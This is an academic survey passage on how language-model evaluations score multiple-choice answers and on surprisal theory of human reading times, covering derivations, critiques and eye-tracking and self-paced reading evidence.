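Label scoring usually reads the probabilities at the first token of the reply. A base model that has seen "Answer:" will probably continue with an answer, but an instruction-tuned model may start with "Sure" or refuse to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable label with the answer that six instruction-tuned models went on to write. These are their results on MMLU:

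| Model | Label and written answer differ | Accuracy, label | Accuracy, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Two scoring methods can give similar overall accuracies even when many individual answers differ. Mistral-7B v0.1's two accuracies were less than a percentage point apart, although its label and its written answer disagreed on about one question in seven. These disagreements matter more in opinion surveys, which have no right answers, because the choices themselves are the result. Llama2-7B's label and written answer differed on up to 66.2% of survey questions, partly because the model often refused to answer.

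Asking for a single letter reduced the mismatch between the most probable label and the written answer for most models, but did not remove it. Showing an example of the format could increase the mismatch. When the example ended in "Answer: C", Llama2-70B's most probable label was C on about 85% of the survey questions, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also change less than the most probable labels when a question is reworded.

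A reply can begin with a valid option letter that isn't the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". It proposes writing the opening of the reply for the model, so that the next token has to be the answer.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing the probabilities of a fixed set of answers can fail completely without anyone noticing. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave almost all the probability to the letter A, because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five numbers had a combined probability of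 about 5 in a trillion, but after their probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1, they still looked like an ordinary forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted which questions a reader would get right no better than chance. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62.

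Before rescaling, Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much total probability the permitted options have, much as Wiegreffe and colleagues did. Guo and colleagues treat a typical total below one half as a warning, but tiny probabilities sometimes still rank answers well. In another test, the same models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but comparing their probabilities gave an AUC of 0.86.

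### Log-probabilities or written answers

Researchers still mostly use log-probabilities for base models and generated answers for chat models. Some prefer log-probabilities for instruction-tuned models too. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, uses them to avoid random sampling and errors in extracting answers from generated text.

Scoring generated answers also suits models that reason before they answer, because the first token's probability is computed before the reasoning. It is the only option when a company withholds log-probabilities, so *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, uses it for Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0.

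Switching between log-probabilities and generated answers can reverse which of two models scores higher. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared the two methods on a cybersecurity test. With log-probabilities, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2%. With generated answers, Gemma-4 fell to 45.7% and Qwen3.6 rose to 85.9%.

Different log-probability scores can also improve at different rates as models get larger. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used another language model to combine each question and answer option into a statement, then picked the statement with the lowest perplexity. They tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on about 89,000 questions. Small models often did better with this method than when they had to write an answer, but written answers improved sharply with model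 size, while results from the statements improved only slowly. For 51 of the models, they also used the ordinary method of scoring each option as a continuation of the question, and those results improved with size much as written answers did.

Bondielli and colleagues take this to mean that larger models, especially instruction-tuned ones, get better at using a question to select an answer, without a matching change in which statements they assign high probability. That seems plausible, but the statement scores also depend on wording, and Bondielli and colleagues did not correct for this with PMI or a similar method, so some of the flat trend could come from the score itself.

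The scoring method also affects results for generated answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's replies to school mathematics problems with three programs for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The limit on reply length had an even larger effect, with accuracy rising from 0.08% at 8 tokens to 93.18% at 1,024. In a separate run with reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 8.4% because it used all its tokens on reasoning and never wrote an answer.

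## The theory that reading effort follows surprisal

When psycholinguists use surprisal to predict reading times, they usually rely on surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of processing a word is a linear function of its surprisal:

effort(word | context) = a × surprisal(word | context) + b

Here a is the effort added by each bit of surprisal, and b covers everything else that affects effort, such as the word's length. Researchers often measure effort as reading time. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, a word with a probability of 1/8 would take 12 milliseconds longer to read than an equally long word that was certain to come next.

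Each halving of a word's probability therefore adds the same amount of reading effort, whether from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/2000 to 1/4000. *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* (Smith and Levy, 2013) contrasts this with a simple guessing account, in which readers guess the next word and slow down by a fixed amount whenever they are wrong. Average reading time would then depend on the probability itself, not its logarithm. A one-in-a-hundred word and a one-in-a-million word would take almost equally long to read, since readers would hardly ever guess either. In surprisal theory the two words are far apart, at 6.6 and 19.9 bits, and the first is closer to a fully predictable word (0 bits) than to the second. A cloze test, which asks people to supply the next word, would probably give both a score of 0%.

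### Hale's parser

The theory comes from *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001). Hale's language model was a probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of sentence-building rules, each with a probability. The probability of an analysis is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses.

Partway through a sentence, many analyses are usually still possible. Hale used a parser that adds up the probabilities of all of them at every word, which gives the prefix probability. A new word rules out some analyses, so this total falls or stays the same, and the surprisal of the word is:

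surprisal(word) = log (prefix probability before the word ÷ prefix probability after it)

Hale assumed that the human parser applies the rules of the grammar directly and uses each word as soon as it arrives. On this view, the work of reading is ruling out analyses of the sentence.

His main example is the garden-path sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell." Readers usually take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell", which fits only if the sentence means that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. Hale used a small grammar whose main probabilities came from 500 sentences of newspaper text. Under this grammar, "fell" had a surprisal of 5.9 bits, and no earlier word had more than 1 bit. In his account, the parser keeps every analysis from the start, and "fell" is hard because it rules out analyses that held most of the probability. Many older theories say instead that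 readers follow one analysis, find that it fails and go back to build another.

The same method explains why "the man who you saw" is harder to read than "the man who saw you". About 87% of the relative clauses in Hale's sample were of the second kind, so "you" was improbable right after "who", with a surprisal of 4.5 bits.

### Surprisal as the size of an update

Hale took the logarithm mainly as a way of scaling the ratio. Levy (2007; journal version 2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived it from a different assumption, that effort is the size of the change in a reader's beliefs about the sentence. He measured this change by the KL divergence, the same quantity that gives a forecaster's extra penalty for reporting the wrong probabilities. The derivation takes five steps:

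1. Before the next word, the reader gives a probability P_old(T) to every complete structure T, meaning a whole sentence together with its analysis.
2. The next word, w, rules out all structures that have another word in that position. The surviving structures had a combined probability of P(w), the probability of w in its context.
3. The reader rescales the survivors so that they add up to 1, which gives P_new(T) = P_old(T) ÷ P(w).
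4. The ratio P_new(T) ÷ P_old(T) is therefore 1 ÷ P(w) for every survivor.
5. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under the new probabilities. Since the ratio is always the same, the average is log [1 ÷ P(w)], or −log P(w), which is the surprisal of w.

Suppose a reader has reached "The horse raced past the barn" and considers only three complete sentences possible:

| Sentence | Probability before "fell" | Probability after "fell" | New ÷ old |
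|---|---|---|---|
| The horse raced past the barn. | 28/32 | 0 | 0 |
| The horse raced past the barn fell. | 3/32 | 3/4 | 8 |
| The horse raced past the barn fell ill. | 1/32 | 1/4 | 8 |

The probability of "fell" is 3/32 + 1/32 = 1/8, so its surprisal is 3 bits. The KL divergence is 3/4 × log₂ 8 + 1/4 × log₂ 8, which is also 3 bits. The second sentence remains three times as probable as the third, because "fell" gives the reader no reason to prefer either.

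In Levy's account, readers don't need to predict upcoming words explicitly, which answers the objection that constant prediction would waste mental effort. They only have to keep track of the possible structures of the sentence, and a word's surprisal is the size of the update it requires.

The proof doesn't show that a larger update takes more effort. One of Levy's reviewers pointed out that changing a set of stored numbers by a lot doesn't necessarily take more work than changing them by a little. Levy replied that the brain plausibly represents these probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes should use more resources. This is a reasonable assumption about the brain, but it can't be derived from the mathematics.

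The equality also requires the reader to keep all possible structures in mind. If people keep only a few, it becomes approximate. Levy expected the approximation to be good because work on automatic parsing suggested that a few analyses usually hold most of the probability. The structures must also include the exact words. If effort depends only on changes in beliefs about meaning, surprisal is an upper limit on effort and can greatly overestimate it. For example, a misspelled word can have a very high surprisal even though the reader knows at once what the writer meant.

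Surprisal theory sometimes makes the opposite prediction to theories based on memory. In many German clauses the verb comes last. If more phrases come before it, the reader has more to connect when the verb arrives, so memory theories predict slower reading there. But those phrases also help the reader predict the verb, so surprisal theory predicts faster reading. Levy found that several experiments agreed with surprisal theory on this point, though some results on English relative clauses seemed to require an explanation based on memory as well.

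### Why the cost might be logarithmic

In 2013, Smith and Levy derived the logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and its processing time without assuming anything about sentence structure. They assumed that people process a word in small pieces, as listeners do when they start on the "can" of "candy" before hearing the rest. By the chain rule, the word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and its processing time is the sum of their processing times.

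Suppose a word with probability p has k equally predictable pieces. Each piece has a probability of p^(1/k), which for large k is about 1 + (ln p) ÷ k. This is so close to 1 that almost any smooth function relating a piece's probability to the effort of reading it is nearly a straight line between that probability and 1. If the line's slope is −h, each piece takes about −h (ln p) ÷ k of effort, and all k pieces together take −h ln p. The total effort is proportional to surprisal, whatever the function's shape further from 1.

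The effect is easy to see with the guessing account, where the cost of a piece with probability x is 1 − x:

| Number of pieces | Cost of a word with p = 0.01 | Cost of a word with p = 0.0001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 6.02 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 8.80 | 1.95 |
| Limit (−ln p) | 4.61 | 9.21 | 2.00 |

The two words take almost the same effort to read if each is processed as one piece, but if each is split into 100 pieces, the rarer word takes nearly twice as much effort, as its surprisal would predict. Smith and Levy acknowledge that the evidence that people process words in pieces is weaker for reading than for speech.

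Smith and Levy (2008), in *Optimal Processing Times in Reading*, had earlier derived the same curve from a model in which the brain prepares for possible upcoming words. Preparing for a word makes it faster to process but takes resources, so the brain should prepare most for likely words. The best processing time for a word therefore depends on its probability. Smith and Levy required the total time to be the same whether they divided the text into words or into smaller units, and only a logarithmic relationship between probability and time meets that requirement.

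Norris's model of word recognition also predicts a logarithmic curve. In this model, readers collect noisy visual evidence until they are sure enough of a word, and the amount they need grows with the word's surprisal. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) found support for a logarithmic effect across several sets of reading data, but we can't tell from the shape of the curve which of these mechanisms produces it.

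### Whose probabilities?

None of these derivations specifies where the reader's probabilities come from. Levy used grammars estimated from collections of text but did not claim that people use them. He thought any model researchers could estimate at the time was almost certainly too simple. For their 2013 study, Smith and Levy used a model that relied mainly on the previous two words. They argued that if the model and the brain are both optimized to predict text accurately, their probabilities should be similar, though they didn't consider the model a theory of how people predict.

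Levy saw an advantage in leaving this open. He called surprisal a "causal bottleneck", because in his theory the structures in a reader's mind affect effort only through the probabilities they give to words. Two very different grammars that give every word the same probability must therefore predict the same effort. A grammar may have thousands of parameters, but researchers estimate those from text. The only parameter they fit to the reading data is the effort added by each bit of surprisal.

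Futrell, Gibson and Levy made a similar case in 2020. They saw it as a strength that the formula for effort contains only the word and its context, because the theory then holds whether readers update their beliefs about parse trees, meanings or something else. Experimenters can therefore test the link between probability and effort before anyone has settled how the mind represents a sentence, and they can take the probabilities from any language model.

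### Is the theory a tautology?

In July 2026, Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argued that this freedom leaves the theory with no testable content. Take any pattern of difficulty, where d(word | context) is the effort that a word requires. It is always possible to define a language model q by:

q(word | context) = exp(−d(word | context)) ÷ Z(context)

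Z is the sum of exp(−d) over everything that could come next, including the end of the sentence, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

−log q(word | context) = d(word | context) + log Z(context)

The surprisal equals the difficulty plus a number that depends only on the context, which is the linear relation that the theory claims.

Suppose only three items can come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. The model gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 nats, each 0.59 below the difficulty. If the easiest and hardest items swapped difficulties, the same recipe would produce another model that fitted perfectly. The recipe needs one technical condition to keep the model from giving probability to sentences that never end. An upper limit on the effort of finishing a sentence is enough, and this seems true of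 real readers.

Cotterell notes that the construction works only if the baseline, b, can vary with the context. A fixed baseline would rule out some patterns of reading times. For example, if a word with probability 1 took 200 milliseconds and each bit of surprisal added 4, at most two possible next words could take 204 milliseconds in the same context, because each would need a probability of 1/2. Ordinary reading data would rarely show a pattern that breaks this limit, because only one word follows each context in a text, and a model can assign that word whatever probability fits its reading time.

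Cotterell compares the problem to the slogan "survival of the fittest", which is uninformative if the fittest are by definition those that survive. Philosophers of biology avoided this circularity by defining fitness as a tendency to survive and reproduce that depends on an organism's body and surroundings, which biologists can study without first counting its offspring. Surprisal theory likewise needs a model that researchers can specify without looking at reading times.

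According to Cotterell, researchers relied for about two decades on an unstated assumption, which he calls the corpus assumption, that the right model is the distribution that produced the training text. Anyone can estimate this distribution from text alone, so reading times could show the theory to be wrong. If the assumption is correct, the true distribution should predict reading effort better than any other, and models should generally fit reading times better as they get closer to it. Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that larger models fit reading times worse beyond a certain size, which is evidence against this.

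Cotterell concludes that the corpus assumption is false, but admits two gaps in his argument. The largest models may not be as close to the true distribution as he supposes, and researchers may have chosen the wrong text. Models of everyday conversation, for example, might still behave as the assumption predicts.

He proposes building the model from facts about the reader that don't come from the reading times it has to explain. Memory is the most promising source. In lossy-context surprisal, which Futrell, Gibson and Levy proposed in 2020, a word's probability depends on an imperfect memory of the earlier words. Hahn and colleagues later worked out which words a reader with limited memory should retain, and three experiments on sentences with nested clauses supported their predictions. Cotterell considers this only a partial solution, because the underlying probabilities still came from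 GPT-2. Another approach trains models on the kind of language that children hear, but nobody has shown that this kind of language guides adult readers.

A defender could reply that the corpus assumption is justified because readers who want to predict well should match the statistics of the language around them, and they fall short only because their abilities are limited. Cotterell accepts this as long as the defender states the limits in advance. Otherwise, the defender could blame any failed prediction on a new limit, and the theory would be as flexible as before.

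Another possible defence is that no theory makes predictions entirely on its own. Newton's F = ma would also predict nothing if physicists could choose a new force for every observation. Cotterell answers that physicists fix their force laws beforehand and test them on new cases, whereas psycholinguists have often chosen models by how well they fit reading times, and a few have trained models on those times.

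The theory is also more testable in practice than the construction suggests. Researchers normally assume one language model for all readers, and Cotterell agrees that his argument leaves aside this testable constraint. If two readers found different words hard, the construction would need a separate model for each. Levy also suggested checking whether the probabilities behind reading effort are close to those people reveal in cloze tests. Cloze tests are too coarse to measure the probabilities of rare words, but they don't involve reading times, so they could supply some of the independent evidence Cotterell asks for.

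Cotterell's proof seems correct, and he doesn't accuse anyone of believing that any language model will do. The proof's practical lesson is that a model's good fit to reading times is much stronger evidence for the theory if researchers chose the model before seeing those times.

### Similar probabilities from different computations

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object to the related habit of treating language models as interchangeable sources of surprisal. They compared small versions of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa with about 52,000 human responses from a cloze test. GPT-2 and Pythia produced very similar probabilities, with a correlation of 0.92. Pythia matched the human responses best, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.45.

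They then applied each model's output step to its intermediate layers, to see which words it would predict partway through the computation. In Pythia, the words that people had supplied became more probable gradually from layer to layer. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, their probabilities changed sharply just before the end. In a second experiment, they counted how many of each model's top ten predictions were real words. Pythia's early layers mostly produced fragments of computer code, while RoBERTa produced real words in its early layers, fewer in its middle layers and more again in later ones.

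This shows that similar outputs can come from different computations, though it may exaggerate the difference. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table of numbers to encode tokens and to predict them, while Pythia uses two separate ones. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think Pythia's separate tables explain its unusual early layers. If so, the output step may be a poor tool for interpreting those layers.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' larger argument uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves and how it solves it. Defenders usually treat surprisal theory as an account of the problem, for which the details of the computation don't matter. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that even such an account should help us understand the problem that readers solve, and that surprisal from an opaque model doesn't. They follow Staub (2025) in writing "Surprisal" for the theory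 and "surprisal" for the number, because showing that the number predicts reading times may do little to support the theory.

They also point to an error in the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of reading data that more than 120 papers cite. In 2025 its maintainers discovered that the self-paced reading times in the original release were misaligned with the text by one word. Researchers had reported that surprisal fit these times well. This may be partly because the effects of a difficult word often carry over to the next one, but a theory about the effort each word takes should be sensitive to which word people were reading.

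Cotterell thinks that the argument about computations would apply to any test of a theory about what the mind computes, because every such test has to get its numbers from some particular algorithm. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues try to limit the argument to "black box" models, but he finds no definition of the term in their paper that would include a transformer but exclude a probabilistic grammar.

Cotterell is right about the narrow claim that effort follows surprisal. Levy's bottleneck implies that only the word probabilities matter for that claim, not how a model computes them. But Buxó-Lugo and colleagues are asking how people form their expectations, and a close fit from GPT-2 does little to answer that. Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's surprising about surprisal*, similarly regard probability as an important cue that helps the brain work out the structure of a sentence, but not as a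 substitute for that structure.

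## Reading-time data from natural text

Surprisal theory predicts that every extra bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. To test this on ordinary language, researchers time people as they read stories, novels and newspaper articles, and compare the time spent on each word with the word's surprisal under a language model.

### How researchers time readers

In an eye-tracking study, people read from a screen while a camera follows their eyes. The eyes rest on one word (a fixation), then jump to another. Readers skip some words and return to others, so a word's reading time can mean several things. Suppose someone reading "The storm flooded the cellar" looks at "storm" for 200 milliseconds, then twice in a row at "flooded" (120 and 100), back at "storm" (150), again at "flooded" (90), ahead to "cellar" (210) and finally back at "flooded" (180). Leaving out the brief jumps, these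 are the times for "flooded":

| Measure | What it counts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | The first look at the word | 120 ms |
| First-pass duration (gaze duration) | All looks before the eyes first leave the word | 220 ms |
| Go-past duration | Everything from first reaching the word until the eyes move past it to the right, including looks back at earlier words | 460 ms |
| Total duration | All looks at the word, at any time | 490 ms |

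Many studies focus on first-pass duration because total duration can include rereading caused by a later word, while the first fixation mostly reflects word recognition.

In self-paced reading, readers press a key to reveal each word, and a word's reading time is the time from that press to the one that reveals the next word. Readers can't skip ahead or look back. In a variant called the Maze task, they choose at each step between the real next word and a wrong one.

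A difficult word can also slow reading of the words after it, an effect called spillover. Smith and Levy found that in eye-tracking data, an improbable word slowed readers on that word and the next one. In self-paced reading, readers slowed little or not at all on the word itself, but they did slow on the next three words. The total slowdown was almost the same with both methods.

A few public datasets, or corpora, supply most of the evidence. Shain and colleagues used the first five corpora below. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used the last one in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*.

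| Corpus | Method | Readers | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Self-paced | 35 | Short passages of American English, 7,188 words |
| Natural Stories | Self-paced and Maze | 178 and 95 | 10 stories and articles, 10,256 words |
| Dundee | Eye-tracking | 10 | Newspaper articles, 51,501 words |
| GECO | Eye-tracking | 14 | A complete Agatha Christie novel, 56,440 words |
| Provo | Eye-tracking | 84 | 55 short passages, 2,745 words |
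| MECO | Eye-tracking | 29 to 54 per language | 12 encyclopedia-style articles, about 1,500 to 3,000 words per language |

The texts in Natural Stories were edited to include more rare words and unusual constructions, so they are less natural than the name suggests. Provo is useful because people also completed a cloze test for its passages. *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, which reported the results of that test, found that only 5% of content words were highly predictable. Most of the evidence from natural text therefore concerns words that few readers would have guessed.

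### The standard analysis

Long words and rare words take longer to read and tend to have high surprisal, so a simple correlation between surprisal and reading time would mix the effects of length and frequency with that of surprisal. Researchers therefore fit two regressions. The baseline predicts reading time from properties such as the word's length, overall frequency and position in the sentence, and the second adds surprisal. Both usually include properties of the preceding words too, to allow for spillover. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) describes a typical version, whose baseline also includes the reading time of the previous word.

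Each regression gives a probability density to every reading time, which is higher when the regression's prediction is close. The reading-time fit is the average gain in the logarithm of this density:

Δ = average of [log f(time | baseline predictors and surprisal) − log f(time | baseline predictors)]

Suppose a reader spends 250 ms on a word. The baseline regression predicts 230 ms and the one with surprisal predicts 240 ms, and both assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 40 ms. The gain for this word is (20² − 10²) ÷ (2 × 40²), or about 0.09 nats. The regression with surprisal will do worse than the baseline on some other words, and Δ is the average gain over all words. Adding even a useless predictor improves a regression's fit to its training data, so careful studies compute Δ on held-out reading times.

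Typical gains are small. In *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024), surprisal added 0.042 nats per word on Brown and 0.016 on Dundee, raising the probability density of the observed times by about 4% and 2%. The size of the gain depends on how noisy the data are. Wilcox and colleagues averaged each word's reading time over all readers before fitting their regressions, and with a multilingual model they found gains of 0.012 to 0.040 for first-pass duration. Nair and Oh kept each reader's times separate and reported gains in ten-thousandths of a nat. Gains can therefore show which of two models predicts a dataset better, but comparing them across studies means little.

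The regression coefficient is easier to interpret. Wilcox and colleagues found that each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 ms to first-pass duration in every language they tested, plus 0 to 2 ms on the next word. Smith and Levy estimated 3.75 ms per bit for English. At that rate, a word with a one-in-a-million chance of coming next takes about 75 ms longer to read than a word that was certain to.

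These rates depend on the language model as well as the reader. If a word takes 30 ms longer to read than a fully predictable one and a simple model assigns it 10 bits of surprisal, the rate is 3 ms per bit. If a better model assigns it 7.5 bits, the rate is 4 ms per bit for the same reading time.

### From English to eleven languages

In a 2013 study that set the pattern for later work, Smith and Levy used the Dundee and Brown corpora and their simple model, based mainly on three-word sequences. Their regression could fit almost any smooth curve, but they found a nearly straight line between surprisal and reading time, from words that were almost certain to words with a probability of one in a million. A drop in probability from one in 100,000 to one in a million slowed readers as much as a drop from one in ten to one in a hundred. When they added a term that would let the line bend, they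 found no sign of a bend in either corpus. Dundee had enough data to examine its ten readers separately, and nine of them showed the effect.

Nearly all the early evidence came from English. Wilcox and colleagues used MECO, whose articles had the same content in every language, to test eleven languages from five families: Dutch, English, Finnish, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. They computed surprisal with mGPT, a large multilingual model, and with smaller models, each trained on Wikipedia in a single language.

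With mGPT, surprisal improved predictions of first-pass and total duration in all eleven languages. The results for first fixations were less consistent, as Wilcox and colleagues expected. The gains were largest in Russian and Dutch and smaller in Spanish, English and Hebrew. Unequal amounts of training text don't seem to explain these differences, because the pattern was similar when each language's model was trained on about 30 million tokens. Nobody has a good linguistic explanation either, since Dutch and English are closely related but the gains were larger in Dutch.

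Wilcox and colleagues tested whether the relationship between surprisal and reading time is linear by comparing straight-line regressions with regressions that allowed a curve. The curved ones did not predict held-out reading times significantly better in any language. This is good evidence against a strong curve, but it can't rule out a slight one, especially with texts of only a few thousand words.

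Newer work has extended the result to Chinese, where an earlier study of a small eye-tracking dataset had found no effect. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) found that surprisal improved predictions on all three Chinese corpora it used, with models of five sizes. In English, the *OneStop* eye-tracking data from 360 readers show effects of surprisal, word frequency and word length on first fixations, first-pass duration and total duration.

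### The shape of the curve

Shain and colleagues' 2024 study is the largest test in English of the curve relating surprisal to reading time, with over 2.2 million data points. It used surprisal from five models: one that counts sequences of up to five words, a probabilistic grammar, the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3. It analysed the data with a neural network rather than a standard regression. The network can learn a curve of any shape and estimate how the effect of a word builds up and fades over the following moments.

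The study then compared this flexible version with several fixed shapes. In one, reading time depended on the raw probability. In the others, it depended on surprisal raised to a power of 1/2, 3/4, 1, 4/3 or 2. A power of 1 gives the straight line of surprisal theory. With a power above 1, each extra bit of surprisal adds more reading time than the one before.

Raw probability predicted held-out reading times worse than any version of surprisal. Reading times kept rising as a word's probability fell below about 2%, a range where they should hardly change if raw probability were the right measure. Among the fixed shapes, surprisal raised to the power of 1 (a linear effect) was best overall, and letting the shape vary flexibly did not significantly improve the predictions. Of the five language models, GPT-2 predicted reading times best, ahead of the far larger GPT-3.

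The evidence against raw probability is much stronger than the evidence for an exactly straight line. Shain and colleagues found that different powers of surprisal often performed almost equally well, and the best one varied with the corpus and the model. A power of 4/3 did better than 1 on the self-paced Natural Stories data, and across all corpora when the surprisals came from GPT-J. With GPT-3, a power of 2 did better than 1.

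Hoover and colleagues had argued for such an upward curve in 2023, in *The Plausibility of Sampling as an Algorithmic Theory of Sentence Processing*. They explored whether readers find the right analysis of a sentence by sampling candidates at random. In the simplest version, a reader keeps guessing until a guess matches the word. A word with probability P takes 1/P guesses on average, so each extra bit of surprisal doubles the work. More efficient sampling methods give a gentler curve that still bends upwards. According to Wilcox and colleagues, the bend was clearest with the best models Hoover and colleagues used, such as GPT-3.

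Shain and colleagues doubt that this result holds for reading in general, because Hoover and colleagues used only the self-paced reading data from Natural Stories. Both groups probably analysed the original release, which had misaligned reading times. GPT-3 may also have trained on some of the texts, since all of them are available online. That could have lowered its surprisal most for the most unexpected words, and compressing the highest surprisal values makes a linear relationship between surprisal and reading time look like an upward curve.

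### Brothers and Kuperberg's challenge

The strongest evidence that reading times follow raw probability rather than surprisal comes from a controlled experiment in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (Brothers and Kuperberg, 2021). They wrote three sentences for each of 216 words. "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class" makes "glasses" easy to guess. Two other openings, "She looks very different when" and "Her mother was adamant that", make the same word harder to guess. About 90 people completed each sentence, and on average they supplied the target word 91%, 20% and 1% of the time in the three versions.

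Another 216 people then read the sentences at their own pace. Brothers and Kuperberg added up the times for the target word and the two words after it, which were the same in all three versions. The averages were 933, 953 and 957 ms. If we divide the total difference of 24 ms as each theory would, the predictions are far apart:

| | From 91% to 20% | From 20% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Effort linear in probability | 19 ms | 5 ms |
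| Effort linear in surprisal | 8 ms | 16 ms |
| Observed | 20 ms | 4 ms |

In a second experiment, 36 people heard the start of a sentence and then named a picture of the missing word. The two differences in naming time were 173 and 47 ms, and a line based on raw probability fitted every participant's data better than one based on surprisal. Brothers and Kuperberg also combined data from eight earlier eye-tracking experiments, with 218 readers in total, and got the same result.

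Brothers and Kuperberg anticipated the objection that cloze tests are too coarse to measure small probabilities. They extended their regressions with probabilities from two language models, a three-word model like Smith and Levy's and an early neural network, but neither explained any more of the variation in reading times.

*Are word predictability effects really linear?* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed both experiments with GPT-2 and reached the opposite conclusion. GPT-2's surprisal improved predictions beyond its raw probability, but not the other way round. The results differ partly because GPT-2 spreads its probability more widely than people do in a cloze test. After "The web had been spun by the large", nearly everyone writes "spider", but "and" and "multinational" are also likely continuations under GPT-2. People completing a sentence may choose the most typical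 ending even when they would have no trouble reading another.

The reanalysis weakens Brothers and Kuperberg's evidence but doesn't quite reverse it. In the self-paced experiment, GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times only about as well as the cloze responses did. The reading times can therefore be described as linear in cloze probability or as linear in GPT-2's surprisal. Which description is right depends on which measure is closer to readers' real expectations, and the fit alone doesn't show that.

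In *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences, and reported a clear logarithmic effect of probability on first fixations and first-pass duration. The effect was clearest with GPT-2's probabilities, which can separate very unlikely words from merely unlikely ones. Nair and Oh's comparison, which used only cloze responses, also supports a logarithmic effect. Across four English datasets, including Brothers and Kuperberg's, converting cloze probabilities to surprisal raised the total gain in log-likelihood from about 92 to 150. The logarithmic account now has the better evidence for reading, though it still fits the picture-naming results poorly when cloze probability is the measure.

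### Why GPT-2 predicts better than people's guesses

Shain and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted first-pass and go-past durations in the Provo corpus significantly better than cloze responses, which are other people's guesses about the next word. This is odd, since the guesses come from humans and the durations measure human reading. In 2026, Nair and Oh investigated why it happens.

They first confirmed the advantage on six measures: self-paced times for Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences, first-pass and go-past durations from Provo, and all three kinds of measure from the UCL corpus, a collection of short sentences from online novels. GPT-2's surprisal improved predictions beyond cloze surprisal on the four eye-tracking measures, but neither predicted the two self-paced measures well. Cloze surprisal did not improve predictions beyond GPT-2's surprisal on any of the six.

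Nair and Oh then handicapped GPT-2 in three ways, each of which removed something that a cloze test lacks:

- **Resolution.** A cloze test has only 40 to 90 responses per word in these datasets. Nair and Oh drew the same number of random words from GPT-2 and counted them as if they were people's answers. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has only a 4% chance of appearing among 40 such draws.
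- **Similar meanings.** GPT-2 can give "couch" and "sofa" quite different probabilities. Nair and Oh sorted its tokens into clusters, 80 in the main analysis, and gave each token the combined probability of its cluster.
- **Rare words.** People in a cloze test seldom write rare words. Nair and Oh gave all tokens below a frequency threshold, ten occurrences per million words in the main analysis, the same small probability.

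All three changes significantly reduced GPT-2's fit to the reading times. When the number of responses was matched, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading times better than the cloze responses did. Much of its advantage may therefore come from measuring small probabilities more precisely, and a cloze test with thousands of responses per word might predict reading times as well as GPT-2 does. The effects were largest on Provo. Removing rare words could have little effect on UCL because its sentences contain only common words.

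Nair and Oh are cautious about what the other two results imply about readers. GPT-2's probabilities fit reading times better when they distinguish "couch" from "sofa", but this doesn't prove that people expect one word more than the other. The probabilities might reflect some other property of the words that affects reading. Nair and Oh suggest testing these distinctions directly, in experiments that use GPT-2's probabilities to choose the words.

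### What the correlation can show

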